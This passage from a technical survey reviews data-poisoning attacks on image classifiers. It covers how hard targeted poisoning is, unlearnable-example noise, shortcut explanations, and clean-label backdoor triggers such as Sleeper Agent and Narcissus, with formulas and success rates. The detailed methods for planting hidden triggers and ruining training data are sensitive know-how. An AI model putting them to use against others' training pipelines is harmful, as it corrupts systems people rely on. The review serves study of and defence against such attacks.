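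The success rate of gradient matching depends heavily on the test conditions. It succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18 with a bound of 16 in earlier tests, but 45% of the time here. Most of that success carries over to MobileNet-V2, but very little to VGG11. Adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates raises the success rate on ResNet-18 but not on VGG11.

The mixed ensemble of six raises the attack's success rate on VGG11 to 35%. VGG11 was one of the surrogates in that test, so the result does not fully support Geiping and colleagues' conclusion that the same poisoned dataset can "generalize across architectures". It shows that an attacker who can list the architectures a victim might use can prepare for all of them at once. It does not show what happens with an architecture missing from the list, and VGG11's 8% in the first row suggests that the success rate can be low.

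Feature matching can beat gradient matching even when the victim trains from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of the benchmark's from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. That was 12 percentage points higher than gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was under 3%. The TinyImageNet result surprised them because they had designed Bullseye Polytope for victims who start from a trained network.

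### Easy and hard targets

Even under common conditions, an average over random targets can hide large differences in success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, aiming each at all nine other classes. They tried each of these 900 attacks on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the tries. In all these tests the attacker knew the victim's architecture, so the figures are optimistic for attacks on a different one.

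By training networks only on clean data, Xu and colleagues could often predict which targets would be hard to attack. They trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each and measured how often the target received its correct label across all epochs and networks, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy. Among airplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest ergodic prediction accuracy and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. One car that the clean networks almost always recognised was vulnerable in 22% of trials.

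A larger budget barely helped with such images. On ten hard targets, success rose only from 63.8% with 1% of the data poisoned to 72.5% with 5%. On ten easy targets, success was still 70% with only 0.1% poisoned. The measure is less precise than these extremes suggest. Over 200 airplanes picked at random, its correlation with success was only −0.144, and on TinyImageNet it did not work reliably. Some of the easiest targets may not have needed poisoning, because a clean network may already have given them the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues excluded such cases when they compared poison classes, but mention no such exclusion for the airplane figures.

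The same target can be easy to turn into one class and hard to turn into another, so they also propose two measures that depend on the attacker's label. The first, poisoning distance, is the size of the smallest single training step that would make a clean network give the target that label:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\; f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta\,g)=y_{adv}\},\qquad g=\nabla_w L(x_t,y_{adv};\,w_c)$$

$w_c$ stands for the clean network's parameters, and $f$ for the label it gives. Gradient matching tries to reproduce the gradient $g$, so $\delta$ measures how far the victim's parameters would have to move if the match were perfect. Xu and colleagues compute $\delta$ by trying a step size, halving or doubling it depending on whether the label changes, and narrowing down the threshold. Computing all nine values for one image takes about 1.3 seconds.

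A target near the boundary between two classes needs a smaller step, as a two-class linear classifier shows. Let $h$ be the target's feature vector, $m$ the lead of the correct class, and $q$ the probability the classifier gives that class. A step of size $\eta$ reduces the lead by $2\eta q\|h\|^2$, so $\delta=m/(2q\|h\|^2)$. With $\|h\|^2=10$, $\delta$ is about 0.11 for a lead of 2, where $q\approx0.88$, and about 0.07 for a lead of 1.

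The other measure estimates how much data the attacker must poison, and comes from a theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023). Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $w_p$. Xu and colleagues use those reached by the single step above. Training comes to rest only where the gradients balance. At $w_p$, the clean images have an average gradient $g_c$ that would normally push the parameters away, so the poisoned images must cancel it. If there are $\rho$ poisoned images for every clean one, with average gradient $g_p$, this means

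$$g_c+\rho\,g_p=0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \rho\,\big(-\langle w_p,g_p\rangle\big)=\langle w_p,g_c\rangle$$

For a linear classifier, the quantity in brackets has a ceiling that no image can exceed, however strange it looks. A single image pulls harder on the parameters as the score for its label rises, but a high score also leaves less error to correct, and eventually the pull weakens. With $n$ classes, the ceiling is $W\big((n-1)/e\big)$, where Lambert's function $W(a)$ is the number $u$ that satisfies $ue^u=a$. (Xu and colleagues print the formula without the inner brackets.) Dividing by it gives the lower bound on the budget:

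$$\rho\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,g_c\rangle}{W\big((n-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\}$$

For ten classes the ceiling is about 1.10, so an inner product of 0.0022 would require poisoning at least 0.2% of the data.

The theorem gives only the minimum budget needed to reach one particular $w_p$, and a different set of parameters might misclassify the same target with fewer poisoned images. The guarantee may also fail if the victim stops training before the gradients balance. Lu, Kamath and Yu state the theorem for linear models with two classes, and Xu and colleagues apply a more general form to deep networks.

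In practice, $\tau$ is a rough indicator of difficulty. On CIFAR-10, its averages ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attacks used, and its standard deviations were larger than the averages. For each of the ten target classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest labels for the attacker to induce. Both $\delta$ and $\tau$ put the two labels in the right order for eight of the ten classes. Both got the order wrong for horses, where the label induced 87% of the time had a larger distance and a higher minimum budget than the one induced 69% of the time.

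## Perturbations that make a whole dataset useless for training

Availability poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy on all clean images, gives the poisoner more freedom than targeted poisoning. In these studies, the poisoner usually owns the images and can alter every one before publishing them. But the images must still look normal, and the poisoner doesn't know who will train on them or how. Because the purpose is often to protect personal data, some papers call the poisoner the "defender" and the person who trains on the images the "attacker".

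Gradient matching can also make a whole dataset useless for training, but not very well. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8, a version aimed at all images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.56% to 53.67%. Two simpler objectives, both published in 2021, brought it below 20%, even though they are opposites. One makes the training images as easy as possible for a surrogate network, and the other as hard as possible.

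### Noise that lowers the training error

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed error-minimising noise. (This is Hanxun Huang; W. Ronny Huang led the work on *MetaPoison*.) The poisoner solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\Delta_i}\;L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

with no entry of $\Delta_i$ larger than $\varepsilon$. (The published formula has the noise under both minimisations, but the text explains that the outer one is over the surrogate's parameters.) Ordinary training adjusts only $\theta$ to reduce the loss. Here the pixels change to reduce it as well, so the noise does part of the work that the network would otherwise have to do. The procedure is:

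1. Start with a surrogate network with random parameters.
2. Train it for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
3. For each image, compute how the loss depends on every pixel value, move each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any change beyond $\varepsilon$. Do this several times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the surrogate's error rate on the altered images is below a chosen threshold.

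The surrogate must train only briefly between changes to the noise. Otherwise it would presumably learn to recognise the objects, and the loss would fall even without the noise.

The idea is to leave the victim's network nothing to learn. With the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. Its magnitude is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p=0.999$, so an image that the network already fits almost perfectly hardly changes the parameters.

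However, the victim's network starts from random parameters, so it has to learn to respond to the noise before its loss can fall. The phrase "nothing to learn" is therefore slightly misleading, since the method works only if a new network learns the noise sooner than it learns the objects.

The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with the same perturbation on all images of a class. Huang and colleagues generated both kinds with a ResNet-18, using a bound of 8, and added them to all the training images of CIFAR-10. Training a new ResNet-18 on the sample-wise version lowered its accuracy on clean test images from 94.77% to 19.93%, and the class-wise version lowered it from 94.95% to 16.42%. The noise also worked on other convolutional networks. With sample-wise noise, accuracy was 29.00% on VGG-11 and 20.25% on DenseNet-121, and with class-wise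 noise it was 16.93% and 14.71%.

Class-wise noise can come from another dataset. Huang and colleagues computed it on ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar-looking ImageNet class, and added the noise to the CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on three architectures fell to around 10%, the level of random guessing. But class-wise noise is easier to remove. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out that averaging the images of a class reveals the noise, because the objects blur together while the noise stays the same.

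### Noise that raises the training error

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, went in the other direction. They first trained a surrogate on clean data and fixed its parameters $\theta^*$. They then looked for noise that makes this network as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the standard way to make adversarial examples, the altered test images of evasion attacks. The only difference is that the poisoner publishes them as training data with their original, correct labels. In the class-targeted version, the poisoner chooses a different class $g(y)$ for each class $y$ and moves all its images towards that one:

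$$\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

For example, $g$ may map dogs to cats and cats to ships, as long as it maps no two classes to the same class. In both versions, the poisoner computes the noise over 250 gradient steps with random augmentation.

With a bound of 8, the untargeted version lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. Noise made on a ResNet-18 also lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 to between 6% and 7.2%, and that of VGG19 to 10.98%. On the full ImageNet, the class-targeted version with the same bound lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted version lowered it to 36.63%. Even with a bound of 4, the class-targeted version lowered it to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, untargeted noise moves most images towards a few classes, so its features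 are weak predictors of the label and the network ignores them.

An accuracy of 6.25% on ten classes is lower than the roughly 10% that random guessing would give, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues explain this with the example of a picture of a dog that the noise moves towards "cat". The altered picture contains features that the surrogate uses to recognise cats, but its label is still "dog". The victim's network learns that these features mean "dog", and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs.

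Several experiments support the explanation. The victims' networks confused the same pairs of classes that the noise had made the surrogate confuse. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without noise, so it had not simply failed to train. Most convincingly, replacing the altered images' true labels with the ones the surrogate gave them raised accuracy on clean test images from 6.25% to 75.69%. The noise therefore contains information useful for recognising real objects, but paired with the wrong label. Relabelling is no use as a defence because it requires the surrogate, and anyone who can train the surrogate already has clean data.

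Huang and colleagues had tried sample-wise error-maximising noise a few months earlier and found that it could not stop a network from learning. They also used a bound of 8 and a trained ResNet-18, but took only 20 gradient steps and describe no augmentation during crafting. These differences may explain the contradictory results. The victim's training schedule also matters, since *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that this noise does less damage when the victim trains for fewer epochs.

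### Altering only some of the images

Almost all the figures above depend on the poisoner altering every training image. When Huang and colleagues added sample-wise noise to only 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 19.93% when every image was altered. A network trained on the clean 20% alone reached 84.30%, so the altered images contributed very little but didn't prevent the network from learning from the clean ones. Error-maximising noise gave much the same result, with 85.34% accuracy when 90% of the images were altered and 82.30% when the network was trained on the clean 10% alone.

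Someone who alters only their own pictures can therefore make them nearly worthless to the victim, but cannot ruin the model. If those pictures form a whole class, the model fails on that class. Huang and colleagues tested this on WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people's faces, by altering the training images of 50 of them. The network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted noise lowered the first figure to 8%.

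The protection was much weaker against face verification, in which a system compares the feature vectors of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Verification still worked well for the 50 protected people, because the other faces were enough to train a good feature extractor. It failed only when the noise covered the entire dataset, which reduced the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

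### Shortcuts and linear separability

Surprisingly, two opposite objectives have nearly the same effect. To find what the perturbations have in common, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each perturbation the label of its original image. The classifier fitted error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise with 100% accuracy, and untargeted error-maximising noise with 91.5%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of classifier reached only 49.9%. The noise is therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart.

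This suggests that the noise acts as a shortcut. It is easier to learn than the objects, so the network learns it first, and then little error remains to drive further learning.

A simplified example shows how such a small change can be such a strong cue. Scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so that a bound of 8 becomes $\varepsilon=8/255\approx0.031$. Take a fixed pattern $v$ of 3,072 plus and minus signs, half of each, in random order. Add $\varepsilon v$ to every image of one class and subtract it from every image of the other. The classifier measures each image along the unit vector $u=v/\sqrt{3072}$, and the noise changes this measurement by

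$$u^\top(\varepsilon v)=\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}\approx0.0314\times55.4\approx1.74$$

If each pixel value varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise changes any one value by only an eighth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Clean images also vary along a random pattern with a standard deviation of about 0.25, because the differences at individual pixels mostly cancel out. But the changes due to the noise all add up, moving the two classes about seven standard deviations to either side of zero, so the sign of a single sum separates them almost perfectly. At ImageNet's usual size of 150,528 values, the same bound produces a shift of 12.2 in pixel-value units.

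In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested directly whether networks rely on the noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on images with error-minimising noise, then moved the noise to different images. For a picture of a truck with the noise from a frog, the correct answer was "frog". The network gave the noise's label 48.97% of the time, compared with 9.97%, or chance, for a network trained on clean data. The first network had clearly learned the noise, but the 49% figure also suggests that its response depended partly on the image underneath.

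If the perturbations work by providing shortcuts, a poisoner should be able to create them without a surrogate. Yu and colleagues did this by assigning each class a corner of a many-dimensional cube and drawing a random point near that corner for each image. They turned each coordinate of the point into an 8-by-8 patch of identical values, assembled the patches into an image-sized pattern, scaled it down and added it to the image. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with roughly an hour for either kind of optimised noise. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.69% to 13.54%, and that of DenseNet-121 from 95.0% to 10.6%. VGG-11 was less affected, with an accuracy of 28.3%.

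The patches were necessary. When every pixel had an independent value, the noise was just as separable, but accuracy stayed high because the victim cropped and flipped the images at random. If the sign pattern above shifts sideways by one pixel, each sign lines up with an unrelated one, and the sum along $u$ drops from 1.74 to around zero. In a pattern of 8-by-8 patches, seven columns out of eight still match, which leaves about 1.52. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar, so clean images also vary more along such a coarse pattern, but this extra variation evidently matters less than surviving the crop.

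### Autoregressive noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed noise specifically for convolutional filters. In an autoregressive process, each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

$$z_t=\beta_1z_{t-1}+\beta_2z_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_pz_{t-p}$$

For example, with $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.5$ and starting values of 2 and 4, the series continues 3, 3.5, 3.25. The filter $(0.5,\,0.5,\,-1)$ gives exactly zero at every position in this series, starting with $0.5\cdot2+0.5\cdot4-3=0$, but it generally doesn't give zero on a series with other coefficients.

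In an image, the process runs inside a 3-by-3 window, where the first eight values determine the ninth. The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, slides the window across and down to compute the rest, discards the random border, and scales the result. Each class has its own coefficients for each colour channel. Two images of the same class receive different noise because their starting numbers differ, but the same filters give zero on both noise patterns.

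Sandoval-Segura and colleagues drew random coefficients that add up to 1 and rejected any set whose filter responded too weakly to noise from earlier processes. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the filter also gives zero on areas of uniform colour, so a plain background doesn't disguise the noise. A response of zero also stays zero when the noise is made fainter. To show how easy the noise is to detect, the researchers set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it identified the class of every perturbation correctly.

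The method needs neither a surrogate nor the rest of the dataset, and the same ten processes worked on CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN, and a third set of photographs. In the following comparison on CIFAR-10, all perturbations are the same size. The squared values of each one sum to 1, which corresponds to a typical change of 4.6 levels out of 255 per value. The figures are the percentages of clean test images each network classified correctly. Both kinds of optimised noise came from a ResNet-18.

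| Architecture | Error-maximising | Error-minimising | Random, one pattern per class | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.84 | 26.94 | 18.45 | 11.75 |
| VGG-19 | 20.34 | 22.39 | 81.98 | 12.35 |
| GoogLeNet | 15.31 | 32.18 | 12.53 | 9.24 |
| MobileNet | 15.38 | 21.36 | 46.61 | 15.17 |
| EfficientNet | 16.21 | 23.86 | 86.89 | 13.47 |
| DenseNet | 18.02 | 28.21 | 9.96 | 14.90 |
| Vision transformer | 41.70 | 40.95 | 74.47 | 19.66 |

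Optimised noise transferred well between convolutional networks but lost much of its effect on the vision transformer. Autoregressive noise lowered the transformer's accuracy to 19.66%, which surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues because they had designed it for convolutions. At half the size, it still limited a ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.28%, compared with 25.04% for error-maximising noise.

Autoregressive noise can also do harm when some of the data is clean. A network trained on only a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 reached 74.97% accuracy. Adding the other 95% with the noise lowered accuracy to 62.69%, averaged over four networks with a spread of 5.58 points, so a victim would have done better to discard the poisoned images.

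### One pixel per class

Wu and colleagues adapted the single-pixel change of Alberti and colleagues to availability poisoning by giving every class its own pixel. A model trained on such images fails on images without the altered pixel, which was a drawback in the 2018 work but is the goal here.

They also chose the pixel with care. Setting the blue value to 0 at a random position, as in 2018, changes almost nothing if an image is already dark or yellow there. For class $k$, Wu and colleagues try every position $q$ with eight target colours $\xi$, in which the red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 1. For CIFAR-10 this gives $32\times32\times8=8{,}192$ candidates. The change to image $x$ is

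$$D(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big|x_j(q)-\xi_j\big|$$

where $x_j(q)$ is the value of colour $j$ at that position, and the candidate's score is

$$G_k=\frac{\text{mean of }D(x)\text{ over class }k}{\text{variance of }D(x)\text{ over class }k}$$

The method applies the highest-scoring combination of colour and position to every image of the class. A high score requires a change that is both large and consistent. Suppose that at one position, $D$ is 2.8 for half the images and 0.2 for the rest. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 1.69, so the score is about 0.9. At another position, $D$ is 1.7 for half the images and 1.3 for the rest. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 0.04, so the score is 37.5. A random choice could easily pick the first position, where half the images barely change.

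The search takes about 30 seconds and uses no network. It lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.01% to 15.56%, and that of DenseNet-121 from 94.10% to 11.45%. Two compact vision transformers fell from 87.46% and 88.98% to about 18%. Accuracy stayed between 14% and 22% for versions of one architecture with 0.37 million to 146 million parameters, so larger networks were no more resistant. The main experiments include no randomly chosen pixel for comparison, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the search.

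Alberti and colleagues had expected larger images to require more altered pixels. Wu and colleagues altered a single pixel in each image from 100 ImageNet classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, and the accuracy of a ResNet-18 still fell from 76.18% to 9.68%. The two attacks have different goals, and Wu and colleagues marked every class, but their result shows that a network can detect one consistent pixel among 50,176.

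The pixel can take any colour, so the change is larger than it seems. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, almost exactly as far as the sign pattern above does with $\varepsilon=8/255$, but it changes only three values instead of 3,072. Because the change is confined to one pixel, it is often hidden by Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square of each training image. Cutout brought accuracy back to 61.68%.

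Wu and colleagues also measured how far the network's parameters had moved from their starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%. The parameters had moved much less in training on the altered images than in training on clean ones. This fits the shortcut explanation, since the network found a solution near its starting point and stopped there. A better solution existed, because a network trained on clean data classified 99.52% of the altered images correctly.

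### A different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs each image with a filter specific to its class, whereas the methods so far add a pattern to the image. For CIFAR-10, the filters are 3 by 3, with a weight of 1 in a random position and random weights between 0 and 0.3 elsewhere. The poisoner convolves each image with its class's filter, divides the result by its largest value to keep it within the normal range, and keeps the filters secret. For the larger images of 100 ImageNet classes, the filters are 9 by 9 with smaller weights. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 takes 10.8 seconds.

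A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 18.48% accuracy on clean test images, down from 94.66%. Detail lost to the blur explains little of this drop, because accuracy was 90.47% when all ten classes had the same filter. The network had evidently learned to recognise the filters, since it classified 99.91% of test images correctly when they were blurred with the correct filters for their classes, but only 2.53% when each class had another class's filter.

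Sadasivan and colleagues also analyse a simple model of the data with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each image is a list of numbers with mean $y\mu$ and independent random variation of variance 1, and the best classifier uses the sign of $\mu^\top x$. The filter $(a_y,1,a_y)$ then adds a fraction $a_y$ of both neighbours to each number. Neighbouring numbers are uncorrelated when $a=0$, but their correlation is $2a/(1+2a^2)\approx0.51$ when $a=0.3$. The best classifier for the filtered data therefore also uses the smoothness of each image, and its boundary changes from a flat plane to a curved surface. Clean images of both classes are equally smooth, so smoothness does not help to tell them apart. They prove that for any nonzero $\mu$ and any filter on one class with $a$ between 0 and 0.5, some filter on the other class lowers the accuracy on clean data, though the drop is not guaranteed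 to be large.

Blurring changes an image most along its edges, by an amount that depends on the image, so the method has no fixed bound such as 8 or 16, and its results are hard to compare with those of other methods. The changes are larger than those of additive noise, which helps the poison withstand adversarial training, where the victim adds fresh error-maximising noise to the images at every step. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that error-minimising noise fails there because the victim's own noise raises the loss again, so the network still has something to learn. But blurring is a familiar problem in image processing, and Kim and Sandoval-Segura found in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) that sharpening the images and filtering their frequencies made them considerably more useful for training.

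### Problems with the shortcut explanation

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) presents perturbations that are effective but not linearly separable, which challenges Yu and colleagues' conclusion that linear separability is what makes availability poisoning work. Autoregressive noise shows how this is possible. Its random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, and the process is linear, so if $\delta$ is a possible perturbation for a class, then $-\delta$ is equally likely. Suppose a linear classifier has the score $w^\top\delta+b$, positive for one class and negative for the other. To classify both $\delta$ and $-\delta$ correctly in the first class, it needs $b>|w^\top\delta|$, so $b$ must be positive. The second class requires $b$ to be negative. No linear classifier can therefore separate the two in general, although a small convolutional network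 does so easily. Sadasivan and colleagues believe that their blur isn't linearly separable either, but their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of three classes.

Linear separability isn't sufficient either. A random pattern shared by a whole class is perfectly separable, since every image of the class carries the same one, yet VGG-19 and EfficientNet still reached over 80% accuracy when trained with it in the comparison above. The patch experiment of Yu and colleagues also suggests that separability isn't enough. A better explanation is that the pattern must be easy for the victim's particular network to learn after whatever augmentation the victim applies. This is harder to check in advance than linear separability, which can be tested by fitting a linear classifier.

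Even then, a shortcut explains only why accuracy falls towards chance. To explain why networks classified dogs as cats in the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, one must add that the noise consists of real features of another class. Both explanations can hold, because features of the wrong class can also be an easy way to predict the label.

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports that networks can in many cases learn features from perturbed data that generalise to clean images, although the shortcut explanation suggests that they learn nothing else once they have found the shortcut. Low test accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it measures the final decision, which may depend on the shortcut even if earlier layers also respond to wings and wheels. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar when they added pictures of ships with error-minimising noise to another dataset.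 The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training and lost the ability later.

This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on such noise to protect photographs, because a victim may be able to recover the useful features. The same paper also introduces Orthogonal Projection, a method for learning from data with class-wise, linearly separable noise. In the two-class example with the sign pattern, this kind of projection would replace each image $x$ with $x-(u^\top x)u$, which removes the noise completely and discards only one of the image's 3,072 dimensions. Autoregressive noise differs from image to image and has no single direction to remove.

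## Backdoor triggers hidden in correctly labelled images

A backdoor trigger is a shortcut, like the noise in unlearnable examples, but the victim's network must also learn the real features of the class, so that it works normally until someone presents the trigger. The attacker can usually alter only a few images. Alberti and colleagues instead changed a single pixel in every image of the class, and the network could no longer recognise the class without that change. Later clean-label backdoors are designed to make a network learn a trigger that it doesn't need for classifying the training images.

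### Why a network ignores a correctly labelled trigger

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) measured how much harder a backdoor attack becomes when the poisoned images must be correctly labelled. Their trigger was a black-and-white 3-by-3-pixel pattern in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. With false labels, as in *BadNets*, about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a very effective backdoor. When they put the pattern only on images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, altered.

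The loss function explains the difference. As with error-minimising noise, an image that the network already fits well hardly changes the parameters. If a picture of a bird is labelled "airplane", the network may give that label a probability of only 0.01, and it can reduce the error only by responding to the trigger. For a marked picture of a real airplane, the network soon gives the label a probability of 0.99 because it recognises the wings, and the gradient on the "airplane" score is then 1/99 as large as for the bird.

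False labels are easy to find, however. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the images in a training set by loss. The set contained 100 mislabelled poisoned images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of these, all with visibly wrong labels.

### Weakening the real features

If the network ignores the trigger because the object is easy to recognise, the attacker can make the object harder to recognise. Turner and colleagues did this in two ways before adding the trigger. In the first, they used a generative network to blend an image of the attacker's class with one of another class, a fifth of the way towards the other class. In the second, they added error-maximising noise computed on a surrogate, much as Fowl and colleagues later did to whole datasets. They limited the size of this noise, measured as the square root of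 the summed squared changes, to 300, which is about 5.4 levels per value if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values.

With error-maximising noise, 75 poisoned images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes, and accuracy on clean images did not visibly change. Blended images worked less well, although they were also hard to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that blending leaves a blurry picture without strong features, so the network can fit the label with only a weak association with the trigger. At test time, however, the trigger must outweigh the features of a sharp picture of something else. Error-maximising noise adds features of the wrong class during training, so the network has to learn an association with the trigger that is strong enough to outweigh them. A test with random noise supports this explanation, since a little noise on the poisoned images strengthened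 the attack, while enough noise to destroy the picture made it fail.

During training, they also measured the loss on the poisoned images with and without the trigger. It was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was learning to classify these images mainly by their trigger. When they altered all 5,000 images of a class, the network failed on every clean image of that class, as in Alberti and colleagues' experiment.

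Data augmentation with random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner nearly useless. Mirroring the trigger into all four corners fixed this, and the attack then succeeded more often with augmentation than without. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, so the network relies more on the trigger. They also made the trigger fainter by changing each of its pixels by 16 levels instead of replacing them. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the dataset. But the attacker can use the full-strength trigger at test time, which raised the success rate to almost 100% wherever the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20% of the time.

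In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's full architecture. In a harder test, Turner and colleagues computed the noise on a VGG-style network trained on a different dataset and attacked a ResNet. They chose this pair because adversarial noise transfers poorly between the two. The attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than adding the trigger alone.

### A fixed wave across the image

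Barni and colleagues changed the trigger instead of the object. Their trigger for photographs of traffic signs is a faint wave of vertical stripes across the whole image,

$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right)$$

where $j$ is the column, $m$ the number of columns, $f$ the number of waves and $\Delta$ the strength. With $f=6$ in an image 32 pixels wide, each wave is a little over five pixels long. They used $\Delta=20$ in training. For handwritten digits on a plain dark background, they used a ramp that brightens slowly from left to right, which their tests showed would be lost among the textures of a photograph.

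The attacker can calculate these patterns without a surrogate model or any knowledge of the victim's network, but must alter a large share of the target class's training images. When 30% of a digit's training images were altered and the pattern had the same strength in training and testing, the success rate ranged from 49% to 73% across four target digits. It fell rapidly when the share was below 20%. Barni and colleagues put the usual requirement for attacks with false labels at 1% to 4%.

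Traffic signs were harder to attack, and the success rates for them cover only the seven easiest classes. Each task was tested on only one small convolutional network, so the tests do not show whether the success rate depends on the architecture. Liu and co-authors instead disguised triggers as reflections in glass, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes as unsuspicious because reflections occur naturally.

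### Triggers and images computed on a surrogate

Targeted poisoning methods also work for backdoors if the attacker aims at many triggered images instead of one target. Goldblum and colleagues describe the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack of Saha and co-authors (2019), which adapts feature collision by altering images of the attacker's class until their features resemble those of other images with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data, so inspecting the data cannot reveal it.

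Sleeper Agent (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) does the same with gradient matching. The gradient to match is now an average over triggered images of one source class, labelled as the attacker's class. The attacker also periodically retrains the surrogate on the poisoned images while computing them, so that the gradients match at the parameters of networks trained on poisoned data as well as clean data. The resulting backdoor works only on images of the source class.

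*Narcissus* (2022) optimises the trigger. Using a surrogate with fixed parameters $\theta$, the attacker looks for one pattern $v$ that makes images of the target class $t$ even easier to classify:

$$\min_{v}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}L\big(F(x+v,\theta),\,t\big),\qquad \text{no entry of } v \text{ larger than } \varepsilon$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of images of that class. This is much like class-wise error-minimising noise for a single class. The surrogate already recognises the class, so the pattern that lowers its loss further consists of features it associates with the class. Because the trigger resembles the real features, it doesn't have to compete with them. *Narcissus* reports that altering 0.5% of the class, or 0.05% of the training set, was enough to make the victim misclassify images of arbitrary classes. On CIFAR-10 that would be 25 images. *Narcissus* also argues that these features are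 as persistent as the real ones, and that any attempt to remove the trigger therefore lowers the model's accuracy first.

COMBAT, by Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), replaces the single pattern with a network that generates triggers. It trains this network and a surrogate classifier in alternation, so the trigger can adapt as the classifier learns the backdoor. However, all these methods require a surrogate and usually take thousands of seconds of computing.

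### Calculating the most distinctive pattern

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) returned to fixed patterns but derived theirs mathematically, to make altered images differ as much as possible from clean ones relative to how much clean images differ from each other.

Let clean images have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how strongly each pixel value varies and how values vary together. Adding a pattern $\delta$ at strength $\alpha$ to every image moves their average by $\alpha\delta$ and leaves the variation unchanged. If a classifier measures the images along a direction $w$, the Fisher discriminant ratio compares the squared distance between the two averages with the sum of the two variances:

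$$\max_{w}\;\frac{(\alpha\,w^\top\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The right-hand side is the value for the best $w$. It is large when the pattern points in a direction in which natural images vary little. For example, if the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a shift of 1 gives a ratio of $1/(2\cdot4)=0.125$ in the first and $1/(2\cdot0.25)=2$ in the second, which is 16 times as large.

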